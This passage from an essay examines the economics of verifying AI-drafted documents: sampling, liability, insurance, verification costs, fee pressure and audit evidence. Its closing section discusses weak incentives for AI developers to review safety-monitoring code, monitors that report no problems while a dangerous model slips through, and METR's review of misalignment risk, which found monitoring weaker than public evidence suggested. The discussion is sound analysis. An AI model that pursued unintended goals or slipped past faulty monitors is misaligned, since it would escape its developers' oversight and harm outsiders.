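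The two reviewers can combine these designs within their 300 hours. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 documents are consequential. Checking all of them takes 125 hours, and checking a random 300 of the other 9,500 takes another 75, which leaves 100 hours for tracing errors and correcting prompts. A signature on a consequential document would then mean that somebody had checked it properly. The routine documents would go out without individual signatures, and the organisation should tell clients that people check only a sample of them.

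If 4 per cent of the routine documents are bad, about 370 bad ones would still reach clients after the reviewers corrected those in the sample. A senior manager should have to accept that number in writing, or pay to reduce it. They may decide it is tolerable for appointment confirmations but not for letters about money.

Someone independent of that manager should check the sample, because whoever chose the volume has a reason to find few errors. An internal audit team could do this in 75 hours a month, or half of one person's time, and could also examine whether the staffing decision was reasonable. Bara suggests planting errors and having outsiders assess whether the checks work. He expects that teams under pressure may drop these practices first, so the audit team should report to the board or to someone else who doesn't depend on the documents going out on time.

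## How competition between organisations affects checking

A manager who must either accept 370 bad documents a month or pay to reduce the number will also consider rivals. Checking makes output more expensive, and clients often can't tell whether anyone has done it. Competition could therefore drive careful organisations out of business, but it could also reward them if clients learn to tell who checks, or if errors become expensive enough for the organisations that make them.

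### Two firms selling the same report

Two hypothetical firms sell AI-drafted reports. Each report costs 10 to make and 30 to check. Errors in an unchecked report cause 50 in harm on average, and checking prevents 40 of that. Both firms ought to check, because the total cost to everyone is 50 for a checked report (10 to make, 30 to check and 10 in remaining harm) and 60 for an unchecked one (10 to make and 50 in harm).

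Each firm, though, compares only the costs it bears. Suppose refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation make a firm bear half of the harm. An unchecked report then costs the firm 35 (10 to produce and 25 for its share of the harm), and a checked one costs 45 (40 to produce and check, and 5 for its share of the harm). A firm that skips the check can charge 40 and make a profit of 5. A rival that checks must either match that price and lose 5 on every report, or lose its clients.

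Checking costs the firm 30 and saves it 40 × s, where s is the share of the harm that the firm bears. The firm therefore gains from checking only when s is above 30/40, or three-quarters.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Cost of an unchecked report to the firm | Cost of a checked report to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 40 |
| A quarter | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| Half | 35 | 45 |
| Three-quarters | 47.5 | 47.5 |
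| All | 60 | 50 |

The cost of drafting is the same in both columns, so cheaper drafting doesn't change whether checking pays, but it does change which reports firms produce. Suppose a report is worth 40 to the client, and the firm bears 25 of the harm from errors while outsiders bear another 25. If a person wrote the report for 40 and made the same errors, the firm's cost would be 65 and it wouldn't offer the report. Once AI cuts the drafting cost to 10, the firm's cost is 35 and it will sell the report, although the total cost to everyone is 60, which is more than the report is worth.

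### Liability, guarantees and insurance

The most direct remedy is to make firms liable for more of the harm. If a firm is liable for 80 per cent, an unchecked report costs it 50 and a checked one 48, so checking is slightly cheaper. But a firm pays only for errors that somebody traces to it. If the law makes firms pay in full but outsiders trace only half of the harm to them, firms bear half, and skipping the check remains cheaper.

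A firm also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the average harm of 50 comes from a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 5,000. A firm with assets of 1,000 would go bankrupt and pay at most a fifth of the loss, even if it were legally liable for all of it.

If clients can see the quality of a report, the result changes without any new law. Suppose the firm and the client each bear half of the harm. An unchecked report causes the client 25 in harm and a checked one 5, so the client will pay up to 20 more for the checked report. Supplying it costs the firm only 10 more. The careful firm could charge 50, make a profit of 5, and still offer a better deal than a rival charging 35 for an unchecked report.

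However, clients pay to prevent only the harm they bear. When an insurer buys AI-drafted letters that refuse claims, the people whose claims it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm. In the example, if the client bears a quarter of the harm and outsiders bear another quarter, the client will pay 10 extra for checking, which only covers the firm's extra cost. The firm gains from checking when it and the client together bear more than three-quarters of the harm.

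A client who can't judge quality can ask for a guarantee instead. If each firm has to compensate the client for any harm, the guarantee costs the careful firm 5 per report and the careless one 25. Their total costs are then 50 and 60, so the careful firm can undercut its rival. This works only if clients discover enough of the errors to make claims. If they discover half, the guarantee costs 2.5 and 12.5, both firms' total costs are 47.5, and the careful firm no longer has a cost advantage.

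The effect of insurance on checking depends on whether the insurer can tell which firms check. Suppose an insurer covers the half of the harm that the firm bears. If it can't tell whether a firm checks, it has to charge every firm the same premium, so a firm that starts checking spends 30 and saves nothing. If it inspects its customers, it can charge 25 for unchecked reports and 5 for checked ones, which gives a firm the same incentive to check as it had without insurance.

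Insurance strengthens a firm's incentive to check when it covers losses that would otherwise bankrupt the firm. If the law required the firm with assets of 1,000 to insure against the whole loss of 5,000, an insurer that inspects would charge 50 for unchecked reports and 10 for checked ones. The firm would save 40 by checking, which is more than checking costs. If an insurer excludes AI errors from its policies, the firm bears the loss itself. A rich firm then still has a reason to check, but the exclusion doesn't strengthen the incentive for a firm that the loss would bankrupt.

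Cheaper checking has the least obvious effect. If a firm bears half of the harm, a thorough check saves the firm money once it costs less than 20. But the cheaper option is likely to be an AI checker that finds fewer errors. Suppose the AI checker costs 2 per report and prevents 20 of the 50 in harm. It saves money for any firm that bears more than a tenth of the harm, so nearly every firm would use it. The total cost per report falls to 42, lower than with the thorough check.

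The firm would then have little reason to add the thorough check. Even if the check prevented 80 per cent of the remaining harm of 30, it would cost 30 to prevent 24. A cheap checker can therefore replace a good one and leave society better off overall, even though the harm from each report rises from 10 to 30. Clients and outsiders would be right to want part of the saving.

### The cost of verification

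Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. For each task they compare what it costs to automate the work with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost to automate is

c_A = task complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

where knowledge includes both public knowledge and a firm's own data. Firms automate a task when c_A falls below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The cost to verify is

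c_H = w t / S

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the delay before the truth becomes known, and S is the reviewer's experience. A firm can afford to verify when c_H is below its verification budget for the task, B.

Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to draft advice on whether a client qualifies for a tax relief. Drafting costs a few pounds. A reviewer earns £400 a day, and the tax office takes 60 days to accept or reject a claim. Experience has no natural unit, so let this reviewer's experience, S, be 20. The cost of verifying the advice, c_H, is then 400 × 60 / 20, or £1,200. If the firm will spend at most £800, it can afford to produce the advice but not to verify it.

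The firm could cut the cost to £600 by learning the answer in 30 days instead of 60, or to exactly £800 by using a reviewer with an S of 30 on the same wage. But experienced people usually earn more. If someone with an S of 40 costs £1,000 a day, c_H rises to £1,500, so verification costs more with the better reviewer. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease".

The two comparisons divide all work into four zones.

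| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The tax advice is in the runaway risk zone. More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and losing experienced reviewers moves them from the left column to the right. Catalini and colleagues expect both to happen.

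The paper summarises the danger as the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If AI can cheaply do 40 per cent of tasks and people can afford to verify 50 per cent, the gap is minus 10 points. If AI improves to 80 per cent, the gap becomes plus 30 points. The figure can be falsely reassuring, because the tasks people can verify may not be the ones AI does. In the first case, if people could verify only half of the AI's tasks, a fifth of all tasks would be done by AI and left unverified despite the negative gap. The paper acknowledges this and says that the risk is determined by the overlap between the tasks AI does and those people can verify.

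Firms may knowingly deploy AI in the runaway risk zone for the same reason as the careless firm in the example. In the model, a firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against the part of the harm it expects to pay for. If it expects to pay for none, the budget falls to the minimum. The budget rises with output and falls as the AI becomes more reliable. Catalini and colleagues add that each firm's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that rivals can use for free, so firms check less than would be best for everyone.

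One prediction is what economists call a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see, so sellers of good products leave.

### Training the next reviewers

People learn to recognise errors partly by doing routine work themselves. In the model, experience grows with routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a rate d. In the long run it settles at

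S = (routine work + practice) / d

If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, S eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles, so the tax advice would cost £2,400 to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money at once, while the shortage of reviewers comes years later and affects its rivals too. A firm that trains juniors may lose them to a competitor that didn't.

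Some evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer juniors. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* cites research showing that employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles has fallen by about 16 per cent. It is too early to tell from this how well people will review AI output in ten years.

Correcting AI drafts creates a problem for senior reviewers, because each correction is an example that developers can use to train the AI. A single expert who refuses to share this knowledge gains little, because a competitor will sell much the same expertise.

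Catalini and colleagues propose that people practise on realistic simulations instead, as law students do in mock trials. An organisation that plants errors in its documents to measure its catch rate could also use those documents for training. But Catalini and colleagues note that if people can simulate a task perfectly, they can also automate it. Simulations can therefore teach only what experts already know.

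### Checking as a firm's main advantage

The same paper also makes nearly the opposite claim, that verification will be a firm's most defensible advantage. Once every firm can produce drafts cheaply, clients will have no reason to pay much for one, but they will pay for a result that somebody takes responsibility for. Catalini expects software companies to move from selling software to selling "liability as a service", and told Murray that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit".

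The effect of competition on checking depends on what guarantees cost each firm. In the guarantee example, a firm that checks well can promise compensation at a cost of 5, while a firm that doesn't would have to pay 25. Catalini and colleagues think the firms that succeed will be those with enough capital to pay claims and good records of past cases, including failures, which make checking cheaper. They expect experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford both, leaving the rest of the market with unguaranteed automation.

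The two predictions are compatible because they apply to different markets. Checking should help an organisation compete where clients suffer from the errors and eventually discover them, as with software that crashes, but put it at a disadvantage where the errors hurt outsiders or stay hidden. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, recommends liability rules so that reckless deployment doesn't outcompete safe scaling, which implies that checking isn't an advantage in every market.

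Company auditing is a long-established market for checking, so it offers some evidence of how competition affects quality. Ho (2026), in *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*, reports that inspectors found at least one deficiency in 35 per cent of the audits they examined in 2025. The share had fallen from 47 per cent in 2014 to 26 per cent in 2022 before rising again. Inspectors often choose riskier audits, and these findings are not about AI. Still, selling audits has not been enough to make firms do them consistently well, even with regulators inspecting their work.

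### Does verification have to take human time?

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their theory from data. They don't measure how many tasks fall into each zone or how fast the gap is growing, and they leave the full mathematics of several extensions to a later version. The theory is most useful for identifying what would have to change, such as the delay t or the share of harm that firms bear.

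The formula for verification also combines two delays that can differ greatly. A client may take a year to discover a wrong fee in a letter, but a reviewer with the client's file can find it in half an hour. A working year is about 4,000 times as long as half an hour, so the choice of delay can decide which zone a task belongs in. The paper uses the long delay because the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known. For an ordinary document with a reliable source, the short delay seems more sensible. Good records shorten it further, which is why the paper predicts that buyers will pay more for output with a verifiable origin.

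Not all verification grows with the amount of output, because the sample size needed to estimate an error rate barely changes. Catalini and colleagues regard sampling as a form of rationing that lowers the share of verified work. That is true if the purpose is to catch every error, but when a sample reveals a faulty prompt, correcting it also improves documents that nobody checks.

The biggest assumption in this argument is that verification will remain limited by human time. *The Verification Bottleneck*, which makes a similar argument about science, cites a figure of 21 per cent for the share of manuscript errors that AI finds. In newer tests using planted errors, the best systems caught over 70 per cent, in the same range as people, and they should get cheaper as the price of computing falls.

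The paper's formula includes AI checkers, whose cost falls towards zero, but it applies a large penalty because the checker tends to share the drafting system's blind spots. The paper assumes the size of this penalty. Measured correlations between models reduce the benefit of a second checker without eliminating it, so adding an AI checker to existing review should still help. However, a firm may see a reassuring result and dismiss its human reviewers. The strongest reason to keep them is that AI checkers still miss most omissions.

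An experiment at KPMG tests the assumption more directly. The firm had AI agents audit the accounts of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, alongside its human staff. Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm* reports that KPMG used more than 100 agents. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG said the agents asked better questions than its accountants about some of the client's finances and examined some issues in more depth, though people still had to intervene. *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026) adds that the firm's head of audit considers people essential.

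This is one company's account of its own pilot, and good questions don't show how many errors the agents would catch. Still, it is some evidence that expert checking can be automated. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff spent four months building the agents, which illustrates the paper's point about experts training their replacements.

### Clients who want a share of the savings

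KPMG has also argued about audit fees as a client. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reprints a *Financial Times* report on KPMG International's fee negotiations with its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK. People familiar with the talks said KPMG argued that AI should make the audit cheaper, and threatened to find another auditor if it didn't get a significant reduction. The fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025.

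Besides citing AI, KPMG argued for a lower fee on the grounds that its accounts were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years, so it is unclear how much of the cut was due to AI. Grant Thornton told the newspaper that good audits rely heavily on human judgement and that its fees reflect the cost of both people and technology. KPMG said that AI can create extra costs as well as efficiencies, and that its main effect on audits will probably be better quality. KPMG's own audit clients could now use its arguments to seek lower fees.

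Banks are making similar demands of law firms. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* interview with Adam Meshel, Citigroup's head of legal, who expects the cost of each transaction to fall significantly if AI has reduced the hours. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) says that Citi asks firms bidding for work to explain their AI savings, and that Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding. HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* reports that Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports that consultants, including Accenture and the Big Four, face the same pressure.

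Client demands for lower prices could reduce the time firms spend on checking, because clients tend to hear about the time saved on drafting. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time needed to make a draft trustworthy a "verification tax" (*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Social Europe, 2026). Suppose a contract used to take a lawyer 40 hours, and now AI drafts it in 2 and checking takes 15. The real saving is 23 hours, but a client who knows only about the drafting may expect 38. A firm that agrees to a price based on 38 hours saved has to do the checking unpaid or skip it.

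Frey's examples suggest that the tax varies widely. An AI assistant made customer support staff about 14 per cent more productive, while experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI tools. Those tools have since improved.

So far there is more evidence of clients asking for lower fees than of clients getting them. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* reports that it isn't clear whether any large clients' bills have fallen, and that big law firms raised their rates by more than 10 per cent last year. If AI cuts the hours on a case by 10 per cent while the hourly rate rises by 10 per cent, the bill falls by only 1 per cent. Citi surveyed more than 200 law firms and found that revenue grew 11.3 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, mostly through higher rates (Bloomberg Government, *Law Firms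 Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds*, 2025).

| Market | Signs of pressure on fees | What happened to fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company audits | KPMG's demand to Grant Thornton | US total reached a record $18.7 billion in the 2025 financial year |
| Legal work | Demands from Citi, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs | Rates up 9.6% in the first nine months of 2025 |

The audit total comes from Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), which also found that average total fees per company rose from $3.14 million to $3.36 million. Part of that increase may only reflect a change in which companies report, since fewer now do and the costs are concentrated in larger ones. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, a survey with 95 responses, found that fees were fairly steady in the 2024 audit cycle. In a poll reported in Accounting Today's *AI driving firms, clients to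 revisit pricing models*, 35 per cent of accounting firms said clients were questioning their pricing because of AI.

Most of the fee figures predate the banks' demands of September 2026, so fees may still fall. Lower fees wouldn't prove that firms had reduced their checks, because a firm could accept lower profits or use AI to check more cheaply. Clients could also protect themselves when firms bid for work. If Citi asked each firm how it checks its AI drafts and what share of planted errors its reviewers catch, a careful firm could justify a higher price.

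### What a scandal costs

Damage to their reputation should make firms bear more of the harm than the law requires. Large clients can leave. Choudhury (2026), in *KPMG 'disappointed' by Macquarie's decision to drop firm*, reports that the Australian bank Macquarie dropped KPMG amid a wider scandal at the firm. But that case doesn't show how clients respond to AI errors, and the published AI failures offer little evidence of this. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 for its Australian report, but nobody has published a figure for the business it lost.

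The refund alone might have justified a simple check. If looking up every source in the report would have cost A$3,000, about 3 per cent of the refund, the check would pay for itself if more than 3 per cent of such reports contained invented sources that someone later exposed. If one report in ten contained invented sources, outsiders would have to expose nearly a third of those reports for the check to pay for itself. A firm that thought its staff were careful, or that its confidential reports would never reach a suspicious reader, could have concluded that the check wasn't worth the cost.

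Incentives probably don't explain every failure. Frey describes how Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations and other AI errors, which the opposing lawyers caught. The firm had strong reasons to check, since it charges high fees largely because of its reputation and its opponents are paid to look for errors. Better incentives can persuade a firm to pay for reviewers, but somebody still has to make sure the review happens before a deadline.

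### AI developers and their own code

AI developers now write most of their own code with AI while racing one another to release better models. Catalini and colleagues describe such a race with a simple formula, in which each competitor's payoff is

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how much the competitor cares about being ahead. Suppose ψ is 1 and two developers each expect to gain 5 points of capability this year. If one pauses to review its code and gains nothing, its payoff falls by 5 compared with carrying on. If both pause, neither falls behind. Each would therefore accept a joint pause more readily than a pause on its own, and without an agreement both do less safety work than would be best for everyone.

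The formula leaves out how review benefits a developer. Faulty code can waste an expensive training run or cause an outage that drives customers away, and developers notice such failures quickly. They have less reason to look for errors in code that monitors a model for bad behaviour. A broken monitor can report no problems, as the coffee brand's automated gate did. If a dangerous model got through, outsiders could bear most of the harm.

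The volume of code adds to the pressure. At Meta, which develops its own AI models, reviewers have taken longer to get to code changes as the number of changes has grown, though that doesn't establish that they miss more errors. A developer could test this by planting faults in its own training and monitoring code and seeing how many reviewers catch.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

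METR's doubts matter for whether competition can reward good monitoring. If customers can see only the public evidence, and that evidence makes a company's monitoring look better than it is, a rival that spends more on monitoring will struggle to win them over. However, METR was reviewing safeguards against misaligned models, so its doubts do not measure how well Anthropic reviews code.
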